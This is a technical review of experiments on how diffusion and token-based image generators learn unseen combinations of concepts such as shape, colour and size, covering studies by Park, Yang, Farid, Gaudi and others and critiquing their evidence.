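Raising the contrast between red and blue does not fully isolate the effect on the image, because the condition contains the colour values, so the two conditions move apart along with the two pictures. The derivative of the image with respect to those values stays the same, and only the distance between red and blue grows. Learning may be faster because a wrong colour causes a larger error, because the network can tell the conditions apart more easily, or both.

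Early in training, the networks produced something close to a training class when given the unseen condition. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation. Which class the networks copied depended on whether size or colour had the stronger signal. A request for a small blue circle produced a small red one if size had the stronger signal, and a large blue one if colour did.

To follow this over time, they plotted the probe's readings for colour and size as a point in a square whose corners are the four combinations. The point for small blue circles moved towards one of the training corners, then turned sharply towards the correct corner. The more unequal the two signals were, the closer the point came to the wrong corner and the longer it took to reach the right one. An equation that moves the target from the wrong corner to the right one reproduces these paths, but it doesn't explain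 the turn, because the timing of the turn is one of its inputs.

Adding more concepts made the task harder. With background colour as a third concept, the model in one setting still could not generate two of the unseen combinations from ordinary prompts after 80,000 steps.

### Hidden capabilities

Park and colleagues took the sharp turn as a sign that the network could already vary colour and size separately at that point, although it still drew the wrong picture. They compare this to the distinction between competence and performance in cognitive science. For example, a bilingual person who speaks only one language in a conversation still knows the other.

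To test the idea, they saved copies of the networks during training and tried two other ways of requesting a small blue circle. The first, which they call overprompting, exaggerates the colour. If blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in training, the exaggerated request might be (0.25, 0.25, 0.75) or even (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The second is a latent intervention, which changes the network's internal representation of the condition. If e is the vector that the network computes from the condition, the intervention replaces it with

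e′ = e + u · e_blue − v · e_large,

where e_blue and e_large are the parts of e that point in the directions for "blue" and "large", and u and v are adjustable weights.

In all five runs, whatever the random starting weights, both methods produced small blue circles only from about 6,000 training steps onwards, which is also when the path turned. With the plain request, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps and others failed. Park and colleagues hypothesise that generative models in general acquire such hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently, even if ordinary prompts do not bring them out.

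The networks could evidently draw a small blue circle before they did so in response to a plain prompt. But the experimenters had to know the right answer to find a request that worked. For exaggerated prompts, they tried five conditions, including the plain one, and reported the best result. For the latent intervention, they searched sixteen pairs of weights. This selection does not explain the result, because chance alone is very unlikely to turn failure into nearly perfect accuracy in every run. But the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both work by strengthening the request for blue.

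The gap between 6,000 and 8,000 steps could also arise because the network responds to the colour values in the right direction but too weakly. The strongest prompt would compensate by raising the excess of blue over red from 0.2 to 0.9, a factor of 4.5. In that case, the skill is only partly learned at 6,000 steps, and prompts should need less exaggeration as training continues. The published scores cannot confirm this because they give only the best of the five prompts at each step.

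Park and colleagues also tried to find which part of the network was lagging. They took the final version of the module that converts the condition into an internal vector and inserted it into earlier copies of the same network. In some runs, but not others, the earlier copies then drew small blue circles from about the time when exaggerated prompts began to work. Park and colleagues conclude in the main text that late training mainly aligns the input with representations that already exist, but in the appendix they claim only that the module and the rest of the network might develop separately in some runs.

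### Hiding "red" from the triangles

For the masking experiment, Park and colleagues switched to shape and colour. They trained on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the colour in a fraction α of the conditions for red triangles but never in those for circles. They then asked for a blue triangle, with nothing hidden.

The main text and the appendix list different concepts for this experiment. The appendix lists shape and size, with 1,000 images for each class. "Size" is probably a mistake, because the same passage says that object sizes vary within each class, and the results concern colour.

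Park and colleagues varied α, the share of the time the word was hidden, across seven values: 0, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100%. With nothing hidden, the network drew a blue triangle. As they hid the word more often, the network needed more steps to reach 80% accuracy, and the triangles changed from blue to purple and then to red. When they always hid the word, the network drew only red triangles. Sample images in the paper show the same change, so the probe is not the only evidence for it.

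The runs differ only in their conditions, so the missing word must have changed the colour. No run included blue triangles, so the experiment shows how an incomplete condition makes a gap in the data worse, but not what the same omission would do if all four combinations were present.

Exaggerated prompts worked here too:

| Experiment | Plain prompt | Exaggerated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Colour and size, complete conditions** | about 8,000 steps in some runs, failure in others | about 6,000 steps in all five runs |
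| **Shape and colour, "red" hidden in 50% of red triangles** | three of five runs still failing after 2,000 steps | 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps |

*Training steps before the network drew the unseen combination.*

The step counts in the two rows are not comparable because the experiments use different concepts. It is also unclear whether the three failing runs would have succeeded with more training, since plain prompts needed far more than 2,000 steps in the first experiment.

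The second row shows that the network did not learn to ignore the colour word for triangles, although that rule fits the training data. If it had, exaggerating the word could not have turned them blue. At 50% masking, the network still responded to the word, but in most runs too weakly to overcome the association between triangles and red. The additive least-squares fit also responds too weakly. Its answer is purple, and would be fully blue if the colour word were 1.75 instead of 1.

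Park and colleagues report this test only for 50% masking. At 100% masking, no triangle ever came with a colour word, so the network would have to learn the meaning of "blue" from circles alone and apply it to triangles. It is unknown whether an exaggerated prompt could still produce a blue triangle in that case.

### A formula for the shift towards red

To describe how masking changes the path of training, Park and colleagues use an energy function:

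L(z₁, z₂) = ((1 − sα) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)².

Here z₁ is the colour that the network draws when asked for a blue triangle, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, and z₂ is the shape, from 0 for a circle to 1 for a triangle. Training moves the point (z₁, z₂) downhill, according to dz/dt = −∇L. For a path that starts at the red circle, (0, 0), the solution is

z₁(t) = (1 − sα)(1 − e^(−2t)), z₂(t) = 1 − e^(−2t).

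The shape always ends at 1 (a triangle), and the colour ends at 1 − sα. In the simulation, s is 0.01, which converts α from a percentage to a fraction, so the final colour is 1 (blue) without masking, 0.5 (purple) at 50% masking and 0 (red) at 100%.

The formula describes the drift towards red but does not explain it, because Park and colleagues assume that full masking moves the target from the blue triangle to the red one, and that partial masking moves it part of the way in proportion to α. L also has no term that contains both z₁ and z₂, so colour and shape develop independently. They develop at the same rate, so each path is a straight line from the red circle to its target. In the experiments with complete conditions, by contrast, the path detoured through a training class.

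The formula also gives every run with the same α the same final colour. At 50% masking, it limits z₁ to 0.5, yet two of the five runs had succeeded with a plain prompt by 2,000 steps. The paper's plots show averages over several runs, so a value near 0.5 can come from a mixture of successes and failures. Some outputs were in between, as the purple triangles among the sample images show. The formula therefore describes the average across runs at best.

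### Tests on photographs of faces

Park and colleagues repeated the experiments with complete conditions on the CelebA portraits, using labelled attributes as the concepts. They used 30,000 portraits for each class, reduced them to 64 × 64 pixels and trained for two million steps.

In the first test, the network was trained on images of men with and without a smile but only unsmiling women. When prompted for a smiling woman, it at first generated unsmiling women, and its images later moved towards the right combination. The main text reports that the network learned to generalise to smiling women, but according to the appendix it had not fully done so after two million steps, and improving on one attribute made it worse on the other. The initial error would fit the theory if gender has a stronger concept signal than smiling. The researchers expected this but could not measure it, because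 nobody knows the function that generates photographs of faces.

The second test replaced smiling with wearing a hat. Requests for a woman with a hat produced women without hats, and plain prompts never worked within the two million steps. Latent interventions began to produce the right pictures after about 500,000 steps. The conditions in this test gave both attributes, so a network can fail this way even when no word is missing.

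Okawa and colleagues had already tried three CelebA attributes: gender, smiling and hair colour. Their network mostly learned the unseen combinations in order of concept distance, but it learned one of them before it had mastered the training combinations, which they attribute to the larger number of women in the data. Their probe for smiling was right only 86% of the time, so its results are less reliable than those for coloured shapes.

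### Why progress can reverse

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, looked for a simple network whose training they could follow mathematically. If a generator correctly draws a requested small blue circle, a perfect probe reads the image as small and blue, so the generator and probe together should return the same concept values that went in. Their simplified task leaves out the images and trains a network to copy its input.

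With two concepts, the training inputs form clusters around the points (μ₁, 0) and (0, μ₂), and the test input is (μ₁, μ₂). Each distance μ_k represents a concept signal, and the spread of the inputs along each direction, σ_k, represents the variety of the training data.

A network with one linear layer computes Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. If the weights start near zero, its output for concept k at the test point is approximately

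μ_k (1 − e^(−a_k t)), with a_k = σ_k² + μ_k²/s,

where s is now the number of clusters. If the spread is small, the network learns a concept with twice the signal about four times as fast. This reproduces the order of learning in the diffusion models and the gradual slowing towards the end. But each concept approaches its correct value steadily, so progress never reverses.

A second layer changes this. Yang and colleagues set W = UUᵀ and train U. The weights w₁₁ and w₂₂ copy each concept to its own output, while w₁₂, which equals w₂₁, leaks each concept into the other's output. A network that copies every input correctly has w₁₁ = w₂₂ = 1 and w₁₂ = 0. At the test point, though, the output for the second concept is

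w₂₁ μ₁ + w₂₂ μ₂,

so a positive leak can raise it before the network has learned to copy the second concept.

For two concepts, the leak changes at the rate

dw₁₂/dt = w₁₂ [a₁ + a₂ − ½(3a₁ + a₂) w₁₁ − ½(a₁ + 3a₂) w₂₂].

Suppose that a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 1, which corresponds to a first concept with about twice the signal of the second. While the leak and w₂₂ are small, the weights change at these relative rates:

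| Weight | Rate at the start | Rate once w₁₁ is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **w₁₁, copies the strong concept** | 8 | 0 |
| **w₁₂, leaks between concepts** | 5 | −1.5 |
| **w₂₂, copies the weak concept** | 2 | 2 |

At first, the leak grows faster than w₂₂. If the leak is positive, the output for the weak concept rises, and the network seems to be learning the new combination. When w₁₁ passes about 0.77, the expression in brackets becomes negative and the leak starts to shrink. The output for the weak concept then falls, and the path turns towards the training cluster for the strong concept. Later, w₂₂ becomes large enough to dominate, and the path turns to the correct point. The error on the unseen combination therefore falls, rises and falls again, while the error on the training data falls throughout.

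The early improvement depends on chance, because the leak is as likely to start negative as positive. In the copying experiments, the reversal was strong when the input had two dimensions, but with 64 dimensions the error only stopped falling for a while. More concepts can produce more reversals. Yang and colleagues chose signal strengths and starting weights to produce repeated reversals, and found cases in which the error fell on three or four separate occasions.

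The same mechanism can also cause a permanent failure. If the leak starts too large or the signals are too similar, the leak can push the weak concept's weight to zero before that weight can grow. In an example with signals of 0.7, 1.7 and 3, the network learned to combine the two stronger concepts and never learned the weakest.

This network also shows a simple form of hidden capability. Once the leak has died out, the output for the second concept is w₂₂ times the requested value. When w₂₂ is still 0.25, a request four times as strong gives the full output. Exaggerated prompts would therefore work before plain ones, even though the network has not fully learned the skill.

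Yang and colleagues tested the predicted reversal in diffusion models, using nearly the same set-up as Park and colleagues' experiments on colour and size. The large circles had a diameter of 70% of the image and the small ones 30%. The difference between red and blue ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. Averaged over five runs, the path for small blue circles bent towards the class with the stronger signal before turning to the correct one, and the error fell, rose and fell again.

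The earlier experiments had already shown the bend, so the rise in error is the better test of the theory. It is still indirect evidence for the mechanism, because the experiments did not measure anything like the leaking weight inside the diffusion models. The theory also assumes complete conditions, so it does not explain why hiding a word turns triangles red.

### What the masking experiment mixed

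Park and colleagues describe the masking as nonlinear mixing, but in their diagram of the framework they define the mixing function M more narrowly, as one that hides some of the concepts. Hiding the colour of only red triangles is nonlinear, and it is also random, because two red triangles with identical concepts can receive different conditions. M is therefore not a fixed function of z unless the random choice counts as an extra input.

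The masking removes the colour word from a single kind of picture, unlike dropping factors at random from all conditions. The network can therefore learn to treat a missing colour word as red.

No experiment in the main text or the appendices uses a condition that mixes the concepts but keeps all the information, either through an invertible linear mixture, such as the code (s + k, s − k) for shape and colour, or through a smooth nonlinear one. The appendices add faces, a third concept, classifier-free guidance and the swapped module, but their conditions still give each concept under study separately. The shift from blue to red is therefore evidence about a missing word, not evidence that nonlinear mixing causes confusion when the condition is complete.

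Yang and colleagues came closest to a linear mixture in their copying experiments, where they randomly rotated the data so that each input number blended several concepts. But they rotated the targets in the same way, so the network only had to copy its input and didn't need to separate the concepts.

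## Experiments with missing, coarse and textual conditions

Park and colleagues removed one word from the descriptions of one kind of picture. Real captions leave out much more and are often coarse. Farid and colleagues (posted October 2025, later revised) tested both missing and coarse information across all the concepts in a scene while keeping the images the same.

The experiments used the same eight kinds of object as Okawa and colleagues. The training set contained 1,500 images of each of the four kinds they trained on: large red circles and the three kinds that differ from them in one factor. The small blue triangle is again the hardest held-out combination, because it differs from the nearest trained combination in two factors, while the others differ in only one.

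The main generator was a diffusion transformer (DiT), a diffusion model that uses a transformer as its network and works on compressed images. Probes classified the shape, colour and size of each generated object, and an image counted as correct only if all three matched the request. The probes were trained on all eight combinations, including blue triangles, which were absent from the generator's training data.

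### Rounded values and dropped factors

The most informative condition gave the exact hue and size of the object in each training image. Farid and colleagues reduced this information in two ways. Rounding replaced the exact values with binary ones, so that every shade of red received the same code. Dropping removed each factor from the condition with a probability of 10%, so about 27% of conditions lacked at least one of the three factors. The test requests always specified all three.

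The network learned all eight combinations when the conditions were exact and complete. Rounding the conditions alone made the results less stable, and some requests for unseen combinations failed. Dropping conditions alone did more damage, and several unseen combinations failed completely. The network did worst when Farid and colleagues both rounded and dropped conditions, as ordinary captions do.

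A typical error after dropping was to draw a large red triangle when the request was for a large blue one. Farid and colleagues attribute this to the red triangle's closeness to the request among the training images. But the large blue circle also differs from the request in only one factor, so closeness alone doesn't explain why the network kept the shape and changed the colour. Requests for a small red triangle sometimes produced a small red circle and sometimes a large red triangle.

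A variation on the earlier least-squares example suggests why dropping does more harm than rounding. Suppose the training triangles come in three equally common shades of red, with colour values of −1.1, −1 and −0.9. If the condition gives the exact shade, the triangles' colour varies with it, so the fitted slope for triangles is 1, and extending the line to +1 gives a blue triangle. If the condition gives −1 for every shade, the triangles contain no information about the slope.

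This experiment keeps the exact shades but replaces one in ten with 0, meaning "not stated". The triangles with no stated colour are just as red as the others, but their value of 0 is so far from the other values that they dominate the fit.

| Colour information for the triangles | Fitted slope | Predicted colour for "blue triangle" |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact shade** | 1 | 1 |
| **Rounded to −1** | undetermined | undetermined |
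| **Exact shade, 10% not stated** | 0.06 | −0.88 |
| **Rounded to −1, 10% not stated** | 0 | −1 |

*An invented example, with −1 for red and +1 for blue.*

The order agrees with the experiment, but Farid and colleagues did not test this explanation. A network can also learn to treat "not stated" as a separate case, which would leave the slope for exact shades at 1.

Classifier-free guidance also hides conditions during training, but it removes the whole condition. Empty conditions appear with both circles and triangles, so training on them does not lead the model to associate a triangle of unstated colour with red.

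Rounding the conditions does not always prevent a network from learning to combine concepts in new ways. Okawa and colleagues describe their conditions as binary digits, and their network eventually generated all four unseen combinations. But Farid and colleagues describe this work as using exact hues and sizes, so it is unclear whether the two groups' results conflict.

### Text in place of factor values

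Language can lose information by describing factors coarsely or leaving them out. Farid and colleagues treat it as a lossy projection of the factors. In the notation used here, this is a mixing function M that rounds a hue to "red" and may omit the size. A text encoder then converts the words into the numbers that the generator receives, and may blend the concepts further.

To measure the effect, the experiments replaced the factor values with sentences encoded by CLIP's text encoder. One version of the sentences named all three factors, and another left some out.

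| Condition in training | Trained combinations | One factor new | Two factors new |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factor values** | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| **Full text** | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| **Partial text** | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |

*Accuracy of the diffusion transformer.*

Text also lowered accuracy on the trained combinations by 23 percentage points. The network has seen examples of each of these, so a failure to recombine concepts can't explain its errors on them. Part of the loss must therefore come from following text less reliably in general. If this general loss is the same for small blue triangles, it accounts for about half of their 48-point drop.

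With partial text, by contrast, accuracy on trained combinations was about the same as with full text, but accuracy on small blue triangles fell almost to zero. The accuracy gap between trained combinations and small blue triangles was 0.4 points with factor values, 26 with full text and 75 with partial text. Omitting factors therefore mainly damaged the model's ability to combine them.

The cause of the loss with full text is less clear, because the comparison changes two things at once. Text is coarser than exact values, and it passes through an encoder that was not designed for this task. The result in the last column also comes from a single combination, the small blue triangle, which is the only one that is new in two factors.

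### Video frames as a condition

A video generator can receive information about a scene from earlier frames instead of labels. Farid and colleagues compared the two sources using simulated clips in which one to three moving objects enter a scene with five to seven stationary ones. The objects were cubes or spheres, in two sizes and two colours. A diffusion transformer given explicit labels did better on objects with two new factors than one that had to rely on the earlier frames.

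Farid and colleagues see a parallel with dropped factors, since in both cases the network has to work out a concept from pixels. The parallel is loose, because a dropped colour is absent from the condition, whereas earlier frames can show the colour clearly without naming it. The result suggests that information also has to be in a form the network can use, which agrees with the earlier point about giving each combination its own symbol.

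### Models that predict discrete tokens

Some failures in this study occurred even when the condition was complete. MaskGIT, an image generator from 2022, received the exact factor values but drew only 0.7% of the requested small blue triangles correctly. It scored 85.6% on combinations seen in training and 52.4% on those with one new factor.

MaskGIT represents an image as discrete tokens. A separate network, the tokenizer, produces them by compressing the image into a grid of vectors and replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. During training, MaskGIT hides some of the tokens and learns to predict them from the rest by assigning a probability to every codebook entry. Its cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct entry, so the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to entries that look almost identical to the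 correct one or completely different. Squared error on continuous values, by contrast, is smaller when the prediction is closer to the correct value.

MaskGIT and the diffusion transformer differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues compared them through two intermediate models, GIVT and MAR.

| Model | Output | Training loss | Hides part of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MaskGIT** | codebook entries | cross-entropy | yes |
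| **GIVT** | continuous vectors | likelihood under a mixture of Gaussians | yes |
| **MAR** | continuous vectors | diffusion | yes |
| **DiT** | continuous vectors | diffusion | no |

Changing from MaskGIT to GIVT greatly improved results on new combinations, and changing from GIVT to MAR brought a smaller gain. MAR did well even though it hides parts of the image, so hiding them does not explain MaskGIT's failure. The diffusion transformer reached similar accuracy whether or not its tokenizer had a codebook, but with a codebook it learned the new combinations more abruptly and was more sensitive to the learning rate.

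Farid and colleagues conclude from this that the continuous output and its training objective account for the difference. However, the two models also differ in their input. MaskGIT receives codebook entries, while GIVT receives the vectors before they are rounded, which contain more detail. The video experiments partly answer this objection, because their diffusion transformer received vectors looked up from the codebook entries and still generated new combinations.

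Discrete models did not always fail so completely. On rendered 3D objects with 240 combinations of colour, shape and size, MaskGIT scored 30% on the most novel group and about 95% on the trained groups. The diffusion transformer scored 100% on every group.

The evidence from real images is weaker, with only 100 generated images tested per model. For CelebA portraits, Farid and colleagues found the real photograph most similar to each generated face. The photograph's attributes matched the request for 27% of the diffusion transformer's images and 21% of MaskGIT's. When they used the five most similar photographs instead of one, the gap widened to 36% versus 16%.

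They also trained two versions of a driving-video model on clips with no right turns by day and no left turns at night, then had each version continue scenes with these missing combinations. The closest real match to the continuous version's clips had the correct combination 47% and 43% of the time, compared with 18% and 14% for the discrete version, which is about chance level. But the discrete version's videos were also much less realistic on trained combinations, so some of the difference may reflect poorer overall quality.

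### A partial repair

Discrete models can generate images quickly, so Farid and colleagues looked for a way to keep the tokens and improve the combinations. They added a second training objective based on the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A small extra network looks at MaskGIT's internal vectors for some regions of the image and predicts the vectors for other regions. The total loss is

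L = L_tokens + λ L_JEPA,

where L_JEPA is the squared error of these predictions and λ sets its weight, which was 0.6 in the experiments. MaskGIT still generates discrete tokens, but part of its training now uses continuous targets.

The addition clearly improved accuracy on small blue triangles, though not to the level of the continuous models. In the simulated videos, the best accuracy on the combination with two new factors ranged from 26% to 56%, depending on which layers received the extra loss.

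The extra objective also seems to separate the concepts inside the network. Farid and colleagues identified neurons related to colour or shape and switched them off. In the repaired model, switching off the colour neurons lowered accuracy by 38 points where colour varied but only 5 where shape varied. Switching off the shape neurons lowered it by 41 points where shape varied and 6 where colour varied. In the standard model, all four drops were between 14 and 18 points. The standard model was less accurate to begin with, so the sizes of the drops are hard to compare across models, but only the repaired model showed a clear difference between the two kinds of neuron.

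A complete condition is therefore not enough. MaskGIT and the diffusion transformer had the same training combinations and factor values, so the difference in their results must come from the models. Farid and colleagues note that the theorems about smooth generators fit continuous models more closely, but do not claim that the theorems explain the result.

### Independent tests from 2026

ICLR, a machine learning conference, listed the study under a new title, *What Drives Compositional Generalization?*, with a subtitle on the importance of continuous training objectives. The abstract recommends shifting towards such objectives. Other experiments suggest that both this recommendation and the one about precise conditions depend on which combinations the training data contain.

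In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers on pictures covering four shapes and eight colours. The conditions were category labels, which are as coarse as words but named both the shape and the colour. After training on 11 of the 32 combinations, the networks drew the right shape in 93% of images of unseen combinations and the right colour in 95%. After training on three quarters of the combinations, both figures were 100%. Conditions therefore don't always need to specify exact hues for a network to generalize to unseen combinations.

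Accuracy on unseen combinations depended strongly on how many colours each shape appeared in. With about 15,000 training images in every case, it was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. More images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. In Farid and colleagues' training set, triangles came in only one colour and one size, an especially hard case, so their finding that coarse conditions do harm may apply mainly when the training data cover few combinations.

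This agrees with *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), which found that the diversity of the training data matters more than its amount. But greater coverage did not help with every pair of concepts. When Sethi and colleagues combined shape with the number of objects, only 10% of images of unseen combinations had the right shape, even when the model had trained on three quarters of the combinations. Most of those images contained touching objects, which the measuring program merged into one.

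*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* criticises Farid and colleagues' study more directly, listing it among those that mostly use single objects and continuous inputs, which provide many more combinations than real captions do. Its own experiments used scenes with several objects, ten categories for each concept and complete labels, yet the decline on unseen combinations appeared even with 100,000 training images. The diffusion transformer performed best when pairing the colours of a sphere and a cube, and worst when pairing an object's colour with its position relative to another object.

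These networks had a continuous objective and a label for every concept under study, so having both does not guarantee success either, as Bradley also found when asking for extra objects. *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling* (2026) reports that discrete tokens can match or surpass continuous representations in image quality once the codebook is large enough, but that result does not cover unseen combinations of concepts.

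The experiments with several objects also gave a different result for text. On unseen pairs, a frozen CLIP text encoder did better than category labels passed through an encoder trained together with the generator. A frozen encoder for category labels did about as well as CLIP, so the advantage probably came from freezing the encoder rather than from using words. The two text results are compatible because Farid and colleagues compared text with factor values, while this experiment compared it with labels as coarse as the text.

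Neither of the 2026 studies with category labels omitted factors from its conditions, so the controlled evidence on omission still comes from Park and colleagues and Farid and colleagues. Both tested omission only with training sets that also lacked some combinations.

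## Experiments with correlated attributes and complete labels

Correlated data can impair a generator even when no label is missing. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested this on handwritten digits in ten colours. Every image was labelled with two concepts, or attributes: the digit and the colour. The three datasets differed only in how often each combination appeared. In the uniform dataset, all 100 combinations were equally common. In the unequal one, half of each digit's images were in two favoured colours, and the rest were spread across the other eight. In the partial one, each digit appeared only in its two favoured colours, except 9, which appeared in just one, so 81 combinations were missing.

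### Adding the scores of two attributes

There are two ways to request a cyan 4 from such a model. One is to give the network both attributes at once. The other is to combine its predictions for each attribute alone. Training hides each attribute 20% of the time, so the same network also learns what images of a 4 look like in general, and cyan images, and images with no attribute given. The sampler then uses the score

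∇ log p(x | 4) + ∇ log p(x | cyan) − ∇ log p(x).

This method is attractive because it is flexible. A user can strengthen an attribute by multiplying its contribution, or exclude one by subtracting its score, as in "a 4 that is not green".

As with the dog and the oil painting, the formula comes from Bayes' rule. It assumes that the attributes are independent given the image:

p(c₁, c₂ | x) = p(c₁ | x) p(c₂ | x).

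Without this assumption, the probability of the pair would not split into one term for each attribute, so there would be no separate scores to add. *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (2026) still starts from it to combine conditions in models that predict discrete tokens.

Attributes can be independent given the image even when they are strongly correlated in the data. A clean picture of a cyan 4 shows both the digit and the colour, so learning the digit adds nothing about the colour. But a diffusion sampler works on noisy images, which leave the attributes uncertain. Suppose half of all objects are triangles, half are blue, and only one triangle in ten is blue. At full noise the image gives no information, so the probability of a blue triangle is 5%, while the product of the separate probabilities is 25%. The assumption of independence given the image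 therefore fails at high noise, when the layout of the picture takes shape. Soiffer and colleagues point out that it can also fail at intermediate noise when the attributes are independent in the data, because noise in general breaks the rule that scores add.

Gaudi and colleagues requested combinations in both ways and used a probe to check the digit and colour of each image. They trained the probe on all 100 combinations, so it had no shortcut to learn.

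| Training data | Both attributes given directly | Attribute scores combined | Measured dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform** | 99.98% | 98.15% | 0.16 |
| **Unequal** | 99.98% | 86.10% | 0.30 |
| **Partial** | 33.14% | 7.40% | 2.75 |

*Share of images with the requested digit and colour. For partial data, the requests are for unseen combinations.*

With unequal data, the network drew nearly every combination correctly when given both attributes. It had evidently learned the rare combinations, and the errors came from adding the scores. With partial data, giving the network both attributes also failed two times in three, which adding scores cannot explain. Sethi and colleagues' networks did about as badly when each shape appeared in two colours on average. Hiding attributes during training may also have contributed, since Farid and colleagues found that dropping factors was harmful.

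The last column of the table measures how far the network departs from independence. A conditional diffusion model can serve as a classifier because it predicts the noise better when given the right condition. Gaudi and colleagues turned its prediction errors at intermediate noise levels into probabilities for each digit, each colour and each digit-colour pair. They then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the pair probabilities and the products of the digit and colour probabilities, which is zero if the two agree. The standard version of this divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, so a value of 2.75 must be on some other scale. The values can be used to rank models, but their absolute size has no clear meaning.

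Across models, accuracy was lower when dependence was higher, and Gaudi and colleagues conclude that broken independence plays a major role in the failures. The unequal dataset supports this well, but the partial dataset is weaker evidence because its missing combinations raise the dependence and also leave the network without examples of those combinations.

### A penalty for dependence

CoInD adds a term to the training loss that penalises dependence. Write q_θ for the distribution that results from combining the network's attribute scores, p_θ for the network's distribution when it receives both attributes, and p for the true one. For the 2-Wasserstein distance W₂, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another,

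W₂(p, q_θ) ≤ W₂(p, p_θ) + W₂(p_θ, q_θ).

An earlier theorem bounds each distance on the right, under some conditions, by a constant times the root of the mean squared difference between the two scores. For the first distance, that difference is what ordinary diffusion training already minimises. For the second, it is the gap between the score for the pair and the combined score. Gaudi and colleagues drop the square roots, which made training unstable, and minimise

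L = L_score + λ L_CI,

L_CI = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c_i, c_j) − ε_θ(x_t, t, c_i) − ε_θ(x_t, t, c_j) + ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

If there are more than two attributes, the program picks a random pair at each training step. A network that ignores its condition makes the same prediction four times, so its penalty is zero. When the weight λ was very large, the network drifted towards this useless solution.

The paper works through a small example, restated here with shapes and colours. Each image is a point in the plane. The first axis represents shape, with circles around −1 and triangles around +1. The second represents colour, with red around −1 and blue around +1. Each combination forms a Gaussian cloud with variance σ², except blue triangles, which are missing.

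In these data every triangle is red and every blue object is a circle. The score for "triangle" therefore points to the red triangles at (1, −1), and the score for "blue" points to the blue circles at (−1, 1). Multiplying the two densities gives a distribution centered near (0, 0), and dividing by the overall density hardly moves it if σ is small. Combining the scores produces something halfway between a red triangle and a blue circle.

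Now suppose the penalty is exactly zero for the three combinations in the data. Adding and subtracting the three equations gives

s(triangle, blue) = s(triangle, red) + s(circle, blue) − s(circle, red).

Each score on the right has the form (centre − x)/σ², so the new cloud is centred at (1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1), the correct place for blue triangles.

This is the rule for additive generators applied to scores instead of images. Like that rule, the penalty works when attributes have separate effects on the image but can mislead when they interact. For the earlier coloured object with two pixels, it would again give the blue triangle a red corner.

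When combinations are missing, the network also cannot minimize both parts of the loss at once. Ordinary training makes the prediction for "triangle" match the one for "red triangle", because all training triangles are red. The penalty for red triangles can then vanish only if the prediction for "red" equals the one for no attribute, which is wrong because the full dataset contains blue circles. The program also computes the penalty only on training images, never for a blue triangle, so any improvement on blue triangles depends on how the network generalizes.

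### What the penalty achieved

The penalty helped most when the attribute scores were combined, but it improved direct requests for unseen combinations too.

| Data | Combined, ordinary | Combined, CoInD | Direct, ordinary | Direct, CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits, uniform** | 98.15% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 100% |
| **Digits, unequal** | 86.10% | 99.95% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| **Digits, partial** | 7.40% | 52.38% | 33.14% | 68.82% |
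| **3D objects, partial** | 51.56% | 91.10% | 95.88% | 99.57% |
| **Faces, no smiling men** | 10.55% | 8.79% | 2.51% | 8.63% |

*Share of images with all requested attributes. The direct CoInD result for partial digits uses λ = 0.5, the combined one λ = 1.*

The 3D objects have six labelled attributes, including shape, size and three colours. An ordinary network generated 96% of unseen combinations correctly when given all the attributes, even though some were hidden at random during training. Most of its errors came from adding scores, which a user can avoid.

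On the partial digits, the success rate averaged 52%, but some unseen combinations succeeded more than 90% of the time and others almost never. In some failed images, the colour came from a nearby training combination. A version of the loss that keeps the square roots, and so follows the theory more closely, reached only 23%.

Excluding an attribute also became more reliable. On the partial digits, requests that excluded certain colours succeeded 53% of the time, up from 5%. To exclude green, the sampler uses 1/p(green | x) as an approximation of the correct factor, 1 − p(green | x). The correct factor levels off once an image is clearly not green, but the approximation keeps growing, so it can push images away from green without limit. Gaudi and colleagues trace some of the wrong attributes to this approximation.

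The models trained on the unequal data were also asked for a 4 without a specified colour. The colours of the resulting images had an entropy of 1.71 bits for the ordinary model and 2.63 for CoInD, where ten equally common colours would give 3.32. Going by the paper's description of the training images, the colours of the 4s among them had an entropy of 3.0 bits. Both models therefore exaggerated the uneven mix of colours in the training 4s, and CoInD's penalty mainly corrected part of that exaggeration.

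The results on faces are much weaker. Gaudi and colleagues trained on CelebA portraits that included no smiling men, then requested smiling men. They also tested LACE, a method that trains a separate network for each attribute.

| Method | Smiling men | FID |
|---|---|---|
| **LACE** | 24.20% | 80.40 |
| **Ordinary model** | 10.55% | 95.41 |
| **CoInD** | 8.79% | 43.76 |

*Combined attribute scores. FID measures the distance from real photographs of smiling men (lower is better).*

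With combined scores, CoInD had the lowest success rate of the three methods, contrary to the claim in the paper's caption that it outperforms the baselines on both measures. LACE succeeded almost three times as often, but its images were much less realistic. The FID is not enough to show that CoInD did better, because a realistic portrait of an unsmiling man resembles one of a smiling man in most respects. The probe for smiles was also wrong on 7.9% of real test images, so a success rate below 9% could be mostly probe error.

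When Gaudi and colleagues increased the contribution of "smiling", the men in CoInD's sample images smiled more broadly and the FID barely changed. The ordinary model added long hair and earrings along with the smile, because everyone who smiled in its training data was a woman.

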